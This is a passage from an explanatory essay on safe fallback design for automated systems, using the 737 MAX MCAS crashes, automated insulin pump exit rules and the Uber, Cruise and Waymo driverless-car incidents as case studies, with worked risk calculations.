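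Checking the code more thoroughly would not have helped much either. MCAS activated when the reading was high and again five seconds after the pilots trimmed, as it was designed to do. This supports the advice of Wilkinson and colleagues to make the safety case for the whole aircraft before applying a software standard to the code.

### Where the investigators disagree

The only probable cause the Ethiopian investigators gave for the loss of flight 302 was that MCAS repeatedly commanded the nose down because of a false sensor reading. All the contributing factors they listed also concern MCAS or Boeing. According to SKYbrary, they judged that trimming with the hand wheel would have taken too much force and time.

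The NTSB agreed that MCAS started the accident. But in a December 2022 response, summarised by SKYbrary, it argued that the crew could have recovered by following existing procedures, and named their inadequate use of electric trim and thrust as a further cause. It also faulted the airline for not preparing its pilots. The BEA's criticisms begin earlier in the flight. It objects that the pilots never carried out the stall-recovery or unreliable-airspeed procedures, and that the captain kept trying to engage the autopilot when he shouldn't have.

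The BEA and the Ethiopian report also disagree about why the sensor failed. The BEA says that the sensor manufacturer's tests and modelling left only one possible explanation, an impact with a foreign object, most likely a bird. The Ethiopian report points to electrical and flight-control problems in the preceding months, which a bird could not have caused. The BEA's explanation is more convincing, because a dead power outlet and an auxiliary power unit that wouldn't start do little to explain why one reading rose to 74.5° in under a second.

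Euronews (2019) reports that Indonesian investigators blamed the crash of flight 610 on a combination of design flaws, inadequate training and maintenance problems.

The American and French agencies are right that flight 302 was recoverable for a time, as the 11 seconds of electric trim suggest, but that doesn't show the fallback was adequate. The NTSB itself wrote in 2019 that Boeing had failed to allow for the effect of multiple alarms on pilots, and that designs should limit the consequences of human error. A procedure that is sufficient when followed correctly can still fail often with a startled crew, and a designer who relies on it needs to know how often.

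### The arithmetic of a common cause

Safety engineers usually estimate the risk of a layer with a fallback by multiplying how often the layer needs the fallback by the probability that the fallback fails. Suppose the layer misbehaves and needs the fallback once in 1,000 hours, and the fallback fails once in 10,000 demands. If the two failures are independent, harm occurs once in 10 million hours.

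Now suppose that in 1% of cases, whatever made the layer misbehave also disables the fallback. Let *D* be the number of demands per hour, *p* the chance that the fallback fails by itself, and *c* the share of demands that also disable it. Then

harmful failures per hour = D × [c + (1 − c)p]

With D = 0.001, p = 0.0001 and c = 0.01, this is about 0.00001, or one harmful failure in 100,000 hours. That is a hundred times the rate calculated by multiplication. A fleet that flies a million hours a year would have ten such failures a year instead of one every ten years.

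A more reliable fallback hardly changes this, because the rate would still be one in 100,000 hours even if the fallback never failed by itself (*p* = 0). The risk from shared causes matches the risk from independent ones only when *c* falls to about one in 10,000. Showing from experience, with 95% confidence, that *c* is that low would take about 30,000 demands without a shared failure, or 30 million hours at one demand per 1,000 hours.

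Engineers therefore have to find shared causes by analysis. For each fault that could make the fallback necessary, they have to ask what else it would do to the instruments, the controls and the people. Boeing's simulator test could not show these other effects, because it created the need for the fallback without the fault that would cause it, so Boeing in effect assumed that *c* was zero.

The 737 MAX record doesn't give a value for *c*. The fallback succeeded on one of the three flights described here, but two of the flights are known because they crashed, and two involved the same aircraft with the same fault. Still, one sensor affected everything from the stick shaker to the throttle, which suggests that 1% would have been an optimistic value of *c* for MCAS.

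### The redesign

Authorities around the world grounded the MAX after the second accident. An FAA review (2022) lists the single sensor, the repeated commands and the extent of MCAS's authority as separate safety issues, and Boeing changed all three. In its statement on the Lion Air report, Boeing said that MCAS would turn on only if both sensors agreed and activate only once in response to a false reading. Pilots would be able to override its maximum movement with the column. Boeing also revised its manuals and pilot training.

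Two sensors that disagree can't show which of them is wrong. This was a serious problem for the network monitor, but it matters much less for MCAS, which is needed only at unusually high angles of attack. The software now fails safe by staying off whenever the sensors disagree, and the pilots fly the 737 without it.

The comparison can miss a common-cause failure, which affects both sensors in the same way. Suppose each sensor gives a dangerously high reading once in 100,000 hours. If the failures are independent, both sensors will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. If 1% of failures have a common cause, such as ice or a maintenance error, both will fail together about once in 10 million hours. Even then, the other two changes allow MCAS to act only once and by a limited amount.

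The limit on the software's authority is probably the most important change for the fallback. After a single limited activation, the pilots can hold the aircraft level with the column and trim when they are ready, so Boeing did not have to make the hand wheel easier to turn. The crew would still have to use the stiff wheel in other stabiliser failures, and would need to slow down and turn it before the load became too great.

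In their final recommendations, issued in December 2022, the Ethiopian investigators asked Boeing to have the flight computer analyse both sensors before any command reaches MCAS, a change Boeing had announced three years earlier. They also asked Boeing to consider how every possible cockpit alert would affect a crew's response. The NTSB had asked the FAA in 2019 to require every manufacturer of large airliners certified in the US to consider alerts in this way, because the assumptions about pilots were not unique to the MAX. It also wanted aircraft to show pilots which action to take first when several alarms sound at once.

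## Automated insulin delivery: returning to a preset dose

When an insulin pump drops out of automatic operation, nobody can remove the insulin already in the person's body. The crew of flight 302 faced a similar problem when they disconnected MCAS, because the stabiliser stayed where the software had left it.

### A preset rate with an algorithm on top

People with type 1 diabetes produce little or no insulin, the hormone that lowers blood glucose. Too little insulin lets glucose rise and can lead to ketoacidosis, a dangerous build-up of acids in the blood, while too much causes hypoglycaemia, or low glucose. Insulet, which makes the Omnipod 5 pump, warns that an untreated level of 55 mg/dL (3.1 mmol/L) or below can lead to seizures, unconsciousness and death. Doctors usually aim for 70 to 180 mg/dL (3.9 to 10.0 mmol/L), and studies report the share of time a patient spends within those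 limits as *time in range*.

The base system is a pump that delivers insulin under the skin. It delivers insulin at a background, or *basal*, rate all day, plus a larger dose, called a *bolus*, when the user eats or wants to correct a high glucose reading. On Medtronic's MiniMed 780G, users can set a different basal rate for every half-hour of the day. The pump repeats this program daily, regardless of the user's glucose level.

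The intelligent layer is an algorithm that reads a glucose sensor and adjusts the insulin every five minutes. It also adapts over days. The 780G bases its basal rates largely on the user's needs over the previous five to seven days, according to *Real-world efficacy of MiniMed™780G recommended settings* (2025). The Omnipod 5 updates its baseline each time the user puts on a new Pod, its small disposable pump. Most of these systems are called *hybrid* because users still have to enter their meals.

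### Exit rules on current pumps

The 780G has an intermediate mode between automatic and manual operation. In this mode it delivers a fixed basal rate, calculated from past insulin delivery and chosen to keep the risk of hypoglycaemia low. Four conditions can trigger it:

- The pump has received no sensor readings for more than five minutes.
- The sensor readings may be wrong.
- The algorithm has delivered insulin at its maximum rate for seven hours.
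- The algorithm has delivered at its minimum rate for three to six hours, depending on the reason.

The screen then counts down from a maximum of four hours. In most cases the user can restore automatic delivery by pricking a finger, measuring the blood glucose and entering the result. If the user ignores the request for ten minutes, the pump can sound a siren. If the countdown runs out, the pump switches to manual mode and starts the preset program. To return to automatic delivery, the user then needs a working sensor and a new fingerstick reading.

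The Omnipod 5 enters a state called "Automated: Limited" after 20 minutes without sensor readings. Every five minutes, it compares the preset rate for that time of day with its own adaptive baseline and delivers the lower of the two. An alarm sounds after an hour, but the pump stays in the limited state until readings return or the user chooses manual mode.

The Association of Diabetes Care & Education Specialists (ADCES, 2026) compares what five current systems do when the sensor stops reporting.

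| System | First response | What happens next |
|---|---|---|
| MiniMed 780G | Fixed rate based on past delivery, for up to 4 hours | Preset rates until the user enters a fingerstick reading |
| Omnipod 5 | Lower of the preset and adaptive rates | The same until readings return |
| t:slim X2 and Mobi | Preset rates after 20 minutes | Automation resumes by itself when readings return |
| twiist | Preset rates within 30 minutes | Automation resumes by itself when readings return |
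| iLet | Automatic doses based on fingersticks, for up to 72 hours | Insulin delivery stops until the sensor reconnects |

Unlike the other systems, the iLet has no manual mode and no preset rates. A user who has been without a sensor for more than three days has to inject insulin by hand, using the recent doses displayed on the pump as a guide. This fallback works only if the user has kept injection supplies and knows how to use them.

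### Insulin that keeps working after the switch

Suppose one unit of insulin lowers a user's glucose by 50 mg/dL, and the preset rate keeps glucose steady when the user is resting and not eating. The pump reverts to that rate while three units from earlier doses are still active. Those units can lower glucose by another 3 × 50 = 150 mg/dL. A reading of 200 mg/dL at the switch looks too high, but the user's glucose is falling toward 50 mg/dL.

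In Simplex terms, the recoverable set depends on the active insulin as well as on the glucose reading. If *G* is the glucose, *S* the fall per unit and *A* the active insulin, the preset rate keeps this user at 70 mg/dL or above only if

G − S × A ≥ 70

*G* has to be at least 220 if the pump reverts with three active units, and at least 120 with one. A monitor that checked only the current reading would treat 200 as safe in both cases.

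Turning the pump off completely has a limited effect. If the preset rate is 0.8 units an hour, turning it off for two hours withholds 1.6 units, which offsets at most 80 mg/dL. Withholding all three units would take 3.75 hours, and by then the active insulin would have had most of its effect. Eating sugar works much faster, but the user has to be awake to do it.

A late return to the preset dose can therefore be the right decision and still leave the user in danger. Suppose a sensor reads too high and the algorithm delivers one unit an hour more than the user needs. If the effect of each unit fades evenly over four hours, the excess builds up to two active units after four hours and then stays there. Glucose keeps falling during this time, and after the switch those two units can lower it by another 100 mg/dL. The 780G prompts the user for a fingerstick after seven hours at maximum delivery,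 so a user with a faulty sensor could already be low when the prompt appears.

The person who takes over needs to know how much insulin is still working. Medtronic defines active insulin as bolus insulin, so by that definition the figure on the 780G's screen leaves out extra basal insulin. In manual mode, the pump's calculator subtracts this figure from any correction dose. A user at 250 mg/dL with a target of 100 would need three units, but none if three were already active. If the figure omits some active insulin, the calculator recommends too much. ADCES reports that the calculators on the t:slim X2, Mobi, Omnipod 5 and twiist count insulin from increased automatic delivery, which makes for a better handover.

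The layer can also leave too little insulin in the body when it stops. After a long pause, glucose may keep rising because newly delivered insulin acts slowly. On the Omnipod 5, if the algorithm had paused insulin before the sensor dropped out, the pause continues until an hour has passed without readings, and then delivery resumes at the lower rate. This preserves a pause that was probably justified, but prevents an old reading from stopping insulin indefinitely.

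The advice to users also depends on which controller is running. ADCES recommends treating mild hypoglycaemia with 5 to 10 grams of carbohydrate instead of the traditional 15, because the algorithm will already have reduced or stopped the insulin. Once the pump reverts to preset rates, the algorithm no longer does this, so the reason for the smaller amount no longer applies.

### A preset rate that nobody has updated

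The preset program reflects the user's needs only as of its last adjustment. On the 780G, the manual basal rates have no effect on automatic delivery, as Medtronic explains in *SmartGuard™ technology*. The algorithm follows the user's changing needs week by week, but the preset rates stay the same, and outdated rates cause no noticeable trouble while delivery is automatic.

Suppose a user needed 1.0 unit an hour when a doctor set the program, and now needs 0.7 after losing weight. If the pump reverts to that program at bedtime, it delivers 0.3 units an hour too much. Over eight hours that adds up to 2.4 units, enough to eventually lower glucose by 120 mg/dL. This excess occurs even though the fallback works exactly as it did when the doctor approved it.

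Medtronic's 780G has a partial remedy. While automatic mode is still running, the pump can warn that the active preset program would deliver significantly more insulin than the user typically needs. It repeats the warning if it leaves automatic mode with such a program active. This is one of the best features of any fallback described here, because it checks the fallback before anyone needs it. But the warning covers only rates that are too high, and a rate that is too low can lead to ketoacidosis.

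The Omnipod 5 protects against the same error by always delivering the lower of two rates, without requiring any action from the user. The algorithms in the t:slim X2, Mobi and twiist instead adjust the programmed basal rates. That gives users a reason to keep the rates current, though a good algorithm may also compensate for a bad rate and keep users from noticing it.

### One alarm, several possible faults

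Sensor errors affect the layer directly. Medtronic warns that paracetamol can falsely raise sensor readings and so cause an insulin overdose. It advises users who take the drug to raise the glucose target temporarily and to calculate boluses from fingerstick readings for up to eight hours. Insulet warns that false high readings can lead to severe hypoglycaemia and that false low readings can suspend insulin for a long time. It tells users to switch to manual mode if they suspect the sensor is inaccurate.

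This fault cannot affect the preset rate, which doesn't depend on a sensor. But on the Omnipod 5, users in manual mode can still enter sensor readings into the bolus calculator. A user who has left automatic mode because of a bad sensor could therefore use that sensor's reading to calculate the next dose. A fingerstick avoids this by providing a separate measurement, much as the base-station counters did for the network monitor.

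Hours of maximum delivery with little effect could have at least three causes. The sensor may be reading too high, in which case the user needs less insulin. The tube under the skin may have come loose, in which case neither the algorithm nor the preset program can deliver insulin until the user replaces it. Or the readings may be right and the user needs more insulin, for example after forgetting to enter a meal. Switching to the preset rate helps in the first case, does nothing in the second and makes the third worse. The manuals are therefore right to include a fingerstick and further checks as well as the switch.

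### A simulated patient with the pump turned off

Phan and colleagues chose a different fallback for the simulated artificial pancreas in their Neural Simplex work. Their baseline controller delivers no insulin, because they reasoned that a controller cannot counteract an excessive dose and can at most stop delivery.

The goal was to keep glucose between 4 and 11 mmol/L (72 to 198 mg/dL). The monitor counted a state as recoverable if, in simulation, glucose stayed above the lower limit with the pump off. The simulation included insulin still active from earlier doses. The neural network regained control if it would not trigger another switch within the next ten time steps.

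The team deliberately undertrained the network to imitate a controller with a wrong model of the patient. It then ran the system from 10,000 random starting points and retrained the network whenever the fallback took over. The fallback took over in 250 of the first 400 runs and in none of the remaining 9,600. In a separate test without the fallback, the original network reached an unrecoverable state in all 1,000 runs, and the retrained network did so in none.

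The improvement is impressive, but the experiment began with a very poor controller, so it provides little evidence of how much retraining would help a good one. The simulated patient is also a set of linear equations, and the controllers had access to its complete state. A real pump has to estimate the active insulin and the effect of a meal from a sensor that may be wrong. Simulations of this kind also leave out patients sleeping through alarms, injecting extra insulin without telling the pump, or wearing a tube that has come loose.

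The definition of recoverability covers only low glucose. Turning the pump off is a good first response to an overdose, but it can't stay off because a person with type 1 diabetes can't go without insulin for long. Commercial pumps that return to a background rate do so to avoid dangerously high glucose, even though this carries some risk of low glucose.

### Why people gave up on the MiniMed 670G

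The MiniMed 670G, which the US Food and Drug Administration approved in September 2016, was the first hybrid system on the market. *Safety Evaluation of the MiniMed 670G System in Children* (Forlenza, Pinhas-Hamiel and colleagues, 2019) followed 105 children aged 7 to 13 for three months at home, after a two-week baseline in manual mode. Their time in range rose from 56.2% to 65.0%, a gain of about two hours a day. None had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis during the three months.

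The pumps left automatic mode an average of 5.8 times per child per week, or about 300 times a year. Most exits followed prolonged high glucose, a failed sensor check or a missed calibration. Users calibrate the sensor by entering a fingerstick reading. The children still spent a median of 81% of the time in automatic mode, and nobody dropped out during the three months. But their families had volunteered for a trial and received regular visits and calls.

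Ordinary clinics had less success. *One Year Clinical Experience of the First Commercial Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Lal, Basina and colleagues, 2019) followed 79 patients aged 9 to 61. At least 28% had stopped using automatic mode by three months, and 33% (26 patients) by a year. Of those 26, 16 gave sensor problems as a reason and only three gave fear of hypoglycaemia. *Six months of hybrid closed loop in the real‐world* (Berget, Messer and colleagues, 2020) followed 92 children and young adults, who used automatic mode 65.5% of the time in the first month but 51.2% in the sixth. Within six months, 30% had stopped using it.

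Another clinic lost fewer users. *Evaluation of real‐life clinical outcomes in Australian youth with type 1 diabetes* (2022) reports that ten of 71 children stopped, six of them within six months. But the children's time in automatic mode also fell, from 78% after four weeks to 63% after six months.

None of these studies compared strict exit rules with lenient ones, and users experienced exits along with sensor alarms and fingersticks, so the studies can't show how many people quit because of the exits themselves. Still, *Closed-loop systems* (2024), a review of users' experiences, lists sensor alerts, calibration work and too many alarms among the main reasons for quitting.

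### Fewer exits on newer systems

Medtronic designed its next algorithm to exit automatic mode less often. *Safety and Glycemic Outcomes During the MiniMed™ Advanced Hybrid Closed-Loop System* (Carlson, Sherr and colleagues, 2022) reports a trial of the algorithm in 157 people aged 14 to 75 over about 90 days. They averaged 1.2 exits a week and spent 94.9% of the time in automatic mode. The most common reasons for exits were users turning the mode off and the countdown running out because of a missed calibration. About a quarter of the exits happened overnight, or roughly 16 a year for each user.

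Part of the drop from 5.8 exits to 1.2 may reflect the older participants, but the 39 adolescents and young adults in the trial averaged only 1.6. Results from ordinary use are similar. A 2024 review, *The role of automated insulin delivery technology in diabetes*, cites data from more than 100,000 780G users, who spent 90% of the time in automatic mode. In *Real world efficacy and safety of the advanced hybrid closed-loop system* (2025), children under seven who moved from injections to the 780G spent more time in range without a significant increase in low glucose, and the gain lasted through the six and a half months of follow-up.

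Manufacturers now advertise how rarely their systems revert. Tandem's *Control-IQ+ Technology* (2026) promotes an algorithm for the t:slim X2 and Mobi that does not leave automatic mode because of persistent high or low glucose or a missed calibration. The company cites a 2026 study in *Diabetes Care* of young people who often skipped boluses, in which Tandem users spent about four more hours a day in automatic mode than Omnipod 5 users. This is a manufacturer's summary of a favourable result. Part of the gap may be due to older Pods, which required the user to switch to manual mode for at least five minutes after too long at maximum or minimum delivery. ADCES reports that the Omnipod 5 now never switches a user to manual mode by itself.

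### What frequent reversion costs

Exits to the preset dose limit how long a faulty sensor or a badly adapted algorithm can control insulin delivery. They also interrupt people at work and at night, and people who stop using the system lose its benefit. Children in Forlenza and colleagues' trial gained an average of 2.1 hours a day in range. If a third of them had given up and returned to their old results while the rest kept that gain, the average would have fallen to 1.4 hours.

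Another problem with exits triggered by prolonged high glucose is that they affect the people with the most to gain from automation. Someone who often forgets meal boluses will have more long highs, more exits and more hours on a preset rate that can't respond to those highs. *The Psychological Implications of Automated Insulin Delivery Systems in Type 1 Diabetes* (2022) describes early evidence that people with poorer glucose control used the algorithm less. This pattern complicates Lal and colleagues' finding that more time in automatic mode went with better long-term glucose. The algorithm probably helped, but good control also made it easier to stay in automatic mode.

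The newer algorithm's record suggests manufacturers could remove many exits without obvious harm. In the trial by Carlson and colleagues, time below 70 mg/dL fell from 3.3% to 2.3%, and nobody had severe hypoglycaemia or ketoacidosis during the 90 days. But 157 people over 90 days make up only about 39 years of use, so the absence of events shows with 95% confidence only that the rate is below about one per 13 years of use. The trial also excluded people who had recently had severe hypoglycaemia or could not feel it coming on, and a faulty algorithm would endanger these people most.

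On this evidence, a pump that is missing readings should switch to a cautious temporary rate and then return to the algorithm automatically, which carries little risk and saves the user from having to step in. If the readings may be false, however, the pump should interrupt the user to prompt for a fingerstick before hours of extra insulin have built up.

Fewer exits from automated mode make the fallback harder to trust. A 670G user who was returned to manual mode several times a week would soon have noticed a bad preset rate. Someone whose pump almost never reverts may not discover it until the first night without a sensor. The less often a pump uses its preset program, the more it needs automatic checks like the 780G's warning about high basal rates.

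## Driverless cars: fallback when no driver can take over

A person whose insulin pump drops out of automatic mode usually has at least several minutes to act. The operator of a self-driving test car may have a second or two, and a driverless taxi carries nobody who can take over. In both cars, the intelligent layer is an *automated driving system*, which steers, brakes and accelerates by itself, and the base system is an ordinary car.

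### A test car with its own emergency braking switched off

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car, a Volvo XC90, had factory-fitted collision warning and automatic emergency braking. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) explains that both switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. Volvo and Uber thought Volvo's systems were incompatible with Uber's, because their radars used the same frequencies and the brake module had no way to prioritise conflicting commands. Uber's layer therefore disabled part of the system it was added to, whereas data-centre operators left their old controls working under the AI.

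The car's recorded data show what happened in the last six seconds.

| Seconds before impact | Speed (mph) | Event |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | 44.3 | Radar detects the woman, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | 44.6 | Lidar, which measures distance with laser light, picks up an "other" object, and the system predicts that it will stay still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | about 44.7 | The classification alternates between "vehicle" and "other" |
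| 2.6 | 44.6 | The classification changes to "bicycle" |
| 1.5 | 43.8 | The classification returns to "other", now partly in the car's lane, and the system plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | 43.2 | The system predicts a bicycle fully in its path, recognises an emergency and suppresses braking |
| 0.2 | 40.5 | The suppression ends, an alert sounds and the system starts a gradual slowdown |
| 0.02 | 39.0 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

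The system discarded an object's earlier positions each time it reclassified the object. It therefore repeatedly treated the woman as a new object and never detected that she was walking steadily across the road. Its design also did not account for people crossing outside a crosswalk.

Uber had programmed the one-second pause, called *action suppression*, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. During the pause, the system checked the hazard and looked for another path, or the operator could take over. The system did not tell the operator that the pause had begun. After the pause, it would brake as hard as its limits allowed only if that could still prevent the collision. Otherwise, it sounded an alert and slowed gradually rather than braking hard to reduce the impact. A collision that hard braking could have prevented at the start of the pause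 might therefore be unavoidable by the end, and the system would then barely brake.

A rough calculation shows how much the second was worth. The recorded speeds put the car about 22 metres from the woman when the pause began. Braking at a constant rate *a* over a distance *d* reduces a speed *v*₀ to *v*, where

v² = v₀² − 2ad

Braking at Uber's limit of 7 m/s², the car would have hit her at about 18 mph instead of 39. At 9 m/s², roughly what police judged the car capable of on that road, it would have stopped just short of her. But Uber also limited how quickly braking could build up, to 5 m/s² per second, so reaching 7 m/s² would have taken 1.4 seconds. With that limit in force, removing the pause alone would have reduced the impact speed only to about 35 mph.

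Volvo simulated what its disabled systems would have done in 20 variations of the woman's movements. The systems warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and began to brake at 1.4 seconds. The car avoided her in 17 variations, mostly because slowing down gave her time to walk clear, and hit her at under 10 mph in the other three. The simulation assumed perfect sensors, so the real systems might have done worse. Even so, switching off a working safeguard without replacing all of it is hard to justify, and the NTSB concluded that doing so had increased the risk. After the crash, Uber made Volvo's warning and braking available during automated driving, kept an object's tracking history when its classification changed, and allowed hard braking to soften an unavoidable impact.

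### How long people take to resume control

Uber's main safeguard in an emergency was the operator, who was supposed to keep her hands above the wheel and a foot above the brake. According to the NTSB, she was looking down towards the centre console, where she had put her phone, for 34% of the time the car was moving. She looked down 23 times in the last three minutes before the impact. The final glance began six seconds before the impact and lasted five, nearly the whole period in which the system was tracking the woman.

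The NTSB named her distraction as the probable cause, and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber for doing too little about *automation complacency*, the tendency to stop watching a machine that seems to work. She had completed this route 73 times in automated mode. Uber relied on an operator to notice a fault after long stretches with nothing to do, much as Boeing had relied on pilots to recognise one at once.

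Earlier on the same trip, about 19 minutes before the crash, the system warned her that it was disengaging, and she took control three seconds later. But in the emergency, the alert came 0.2 seconds before the impact.

Experiments suggest that three seconds is fairly quick. For *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles* (2017), Eriksson and Stanton had 26 people take over from an automated car in a motorway simulator at 70 mph, without an emergency. The drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds. At that speed, a car covers about half a mile (800 m) in 25.7 seconds. People react faster when they see danger, so these figures probably overstate the delay in a real emergency. But drivers also need time to regain full control once they have the wheel. In another simulator study, *Transition to manual* (2014), Merat and colleagues found that drivers needed about 35 to 40 seconds to steady their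 steering after taking over.

A designer has to plan for drivers who are slow to take over as well as typical ones. A person can be a reasonable fallback when the system can predict the need well in advance, for instance because the car is about to leave its mapped area. For a hazard that the system detects only 1.2 seconds ahead, the car needs a fallback that does not depend on the driver.

### The minimal risk condition

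In a car without a driver, that fallback ends in a *minimal risk condition*. *Minimal risk condition* (2020), from the British standards body BSI, defines this as a "stable, stopped condition" that reduces the risk of a crash when the car can't complete its trip. The cause might be a mechanical breakdown, a failure of the driving system, or conditions the system wasn't designed for. BSI's first definition, published five months earlier, described a state in which the likelihood of a collision "is minimised". The change was sensible, since no car can prove that it has found the safest possible place to stop.

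A parked car is about as close to fail-safe as a road vehicle gets, but the driving system must stay fail-operational until the car is parked. It must still detect its surroundings, steer and brake, perhaps with the same fault that made it end the trip. ISO (2024), the international standards body, distinguishes a stop in the traffic lane from a stop on the shoulder. Stopping in the lane requires less of a damaged car but leaves it where others may hit it. Reaching the shoulder requires the car to detect what is beside it.

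Stanford CIS (2022), the Center for Internet and Society at Stanford Law School, found that engineers use the term ambiguously. It may mean the best state a car can attain given the limits of its driving system, or the state it should attain given only the road and the rest of the vehicle. Suppose a car stops in the middle lane of a motorway because its software can't change lanes safely with one sensor broken. This is the best state the car could attain, but other drivers could reasonably expect a better one. The first meaning rewards bad design because it holds a less capable driving system to a lower standard.

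### Why a Cruise taxi moved after hitting a pedestrian

On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a hit-and-run driver struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi belonging to Cruise, General Motors' self-driving subsidiary. The taxi hit her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), according to Smart Cities Dive. It stopped, then drove on with her underneath. She survived with injuries.

The engineering firm Exponent analysed the car's behaviour for the company. According to Axios' *Cruise "deeply remorseful" after scathing report on robotaxi pedestrian incident* (2024), Exponent found that the taxi had correctly detected, classified and tracked both the pedestrian and the other car before the impact. The software's model of the situation became wrong only after the impact.

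Carrier Management (2024) lists three errors that Exponent identified: the car didn't detect where the woman was, it misjudged which part of the car had hit her, and it was wrong about its own position. Fox Business' *Analysis reveals how GM's Cruise robotaxi struck and dragged pedestrian 20 feet* describes how these errors combined. She had fallen out of view of the lidar's object detection, and the left wheel ran over her before the car came to a halt. The software mistook the frontal impact for a side collision, after which the car was programmed to pull over to the kerb instead of making an emergency stop and staying put. It also failed to recognise that it was already in the lane beside the kerb. It therefore dragged her forward about 20 feet (6 m) at 7.7 mph (12 km/h).

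Pulling over is a good response to a scraped door, since a car that stops in its lane blocks traffic and may get hit again. Cruise also had reason to prefer pulling over because people had complained about its stranded taxis almost since the service began. The fault lay in how the car chose between pulling over and stopping in its lane, each of which is right in some circumstances. It relied on the same information about its surroundings that the collision had just shown to be incomplete, because a person it had been tracking was no longer in view.

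Dragging a person is also far worse than blocking a lane. If it is *k* times as bad, the car should move only if the probability that someone is under or against it is below about 1/*k*. With *k* at 10,000, moving would require about 99.99% confidence that nobody is there. An automated system can rarely reach that confidence just after the car has hit something it can't identify. The car should therefore stay still by default after an unexplained impact on a city street, although staying still won't always be right, for example on a railway crossing.

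Cruise reached a similar conclusion when it recalled its software in November 2023. NHTSA, the US vehicle safety regulator, quotes the company's description of the defect, which says the car might try to pull over "instead of remaining stationary" after certain collisions. Pulling over would have taken only a few seconds, so a remote employee could hardly have stopped it in time.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, partly on the grounds that the company had not disclosed the dragging at a meeting the morning after the collision. A regulator who hears about the impact but not the car's movement afterwards will investigate the wrong part of the system. Lion Air's defect entry was similarly incomplete, recording some symptoms but not the reversion.

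### The San Francisco power cut

Two years later, driverless cars in the same city blocked traffic by stopping. On 20 December 2025, a power cut affected nearly a third of San Francisco and put out traffic lights across the city. Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025) reports that as many as 130,000 customers lost power. It also describes videos of several driverless taxis belonging to Waymo, Google's sister company, stopped in the middle of streets with their hazard lights flashing.

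According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), the cars treat a junction with dark traffic lights as a four-way stop, where vehicles take turns, but sometimes request confirmation before proceeding. They crossed more than 7,000 dark junctions that day. But so many cars requested confirmation at about the same time that the requests backed up, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

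Waymo says it introduced these checks out of caution when its service was new, and that they had worked in smaller power cuts. Waymo suspended the service as the outage went on and the city asked people to stay off the streets. It had its cars pull over and park, then brought them back to depots in groups.

The company then began an update that gives cars information about regional power cuts, so that they can cross dark junctions more decisively. It also promised to revise its emergency procedures and its training for first responders. The update addresses the main cause of the backlog, but it relies more on the car's own decisions at junctions where other drivers may be confused. The 7,000 crossings are encouraging evidence that those decisions are sound, though they would be better evidence if Waymo had said how many the cars made without confirmation.

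### When a whole fleet needs the same fallback

Waiting a minute for advice at a dark junction is safe for one car, provided that others can get round it. It becomes a problem when hundreds of cars share the same remote assistants. Suppose a fleet has 800 cars and ten assistants, and each request takes half a minute to answer (these numbers are invented, not Waymo's). The assistants can answer 20 requests a minute. If each car normally asks about once an hour, they receive about 13 a minute and keep up easily.

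Now a power cut makes each car ask after every five minutes of driving. The assistants still answer only 20 requests a minute, so each of the 800 cars gets an answer once every 40 minutes. It spends five of those minutes driving and the other 35 standing still. In general, with *N* cars, *c* assistants, *s* minutes per answer and *T* minutes of driving between requests, the average wait in an overloaded system is about

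W = Ns/c − T − s

Here that is 34.5 minutes, and about 700 cars are stopped in the street at any moment. None of them has a fault, and an assistant could handle any one car's request in half a minute.

Modest improvements barely help once the system is overloaded. Halving the rate at which cars ask for help raises *T* to ten minutes but only cuts the wait to 29.5 minutes. The queue disappears only if the cars drive for about 40 minutes between requests, or if the company has at least 73 assistants instead of ten. Keeping that many people ready for a rare power cut would be expensive, so removing most of the requests, as Waymo set out to do, is more practical.

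Estimates of how many assistants a fleet needs usually assume that cars get into difficulty independently, but a power cut can affect the whole fleet at once. A large enough outage could also weaken the mobile network that carries the cars' requests for help. Thorough testing of a single car won't reveal these problems because they arise only across a fleet.

In a comment on the outage, Stanford CIS points out that some of the stopped taxis were blocking others, so clearing the jam might mean releasing particular cars first. Remote assistance that treats each car as independent is poorly suited to that. Even pulling over depends on what other cars do, because kerb space is limited. A fleet therefore needs fallbacks for the whole group, such as sending cars away from a blacked-out district while the remote assistants can still keep up.

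### What the rules require in late 2026

The most important new rules come from the United Nations, whose vehicle-regulation forum adopted them in June 2026 in two legal forms with the same technical content. One is a global technical regulation, which countries must work into their own law. The other is UN Regulation No. 185, under which countries recognise each other's approvals. The UN sent the draft of Regulation No. 185 to member countries on 30 July (United Nations, 2026). It takes effect unless more than a fifth of them object within six months, so it can't come into force before the end of January 2027.

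The rules distinguish systems that rely on a *fallback user*, a person who must resume control on request, from systems that don't. AUTOCRYPT's *The UN GTR for ADS*, a summary from a vehicle-security company, explains that a system with a fallback user must check that the person is ready before handing over control. If the person is unavailable or doesn't respond, the car must bring itself to a "mitigated risk condition", the UN's term for a minimal risk condition.

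The rules state when a car must fall back, but not how it should do so or what state it should end in. Under proposed guidance, summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car would be expected to stop fully with the parking brake on. Possible examples include stopping in the lane, on the shoulder, off the motorway or in the nearest parking space. This flexibility is reasonable because no single manoeuvre suits every road, but it leaves the decision that went wrong in the Cruise collision almost entirely to the manufacturer.

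Reporting has a similar gap. Manufacturers have to report when a car needs to reach a mitigated risk condition and fails. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a paper submitted to the UN working group, points out that this requirement doesn't cover a car that stops in an unsafe place or comes into conflict with others on the way. A taxi that drags someone and then stops safely at the kerb would count as having reached the condition, although the collision itself should still be reportable under other headings.

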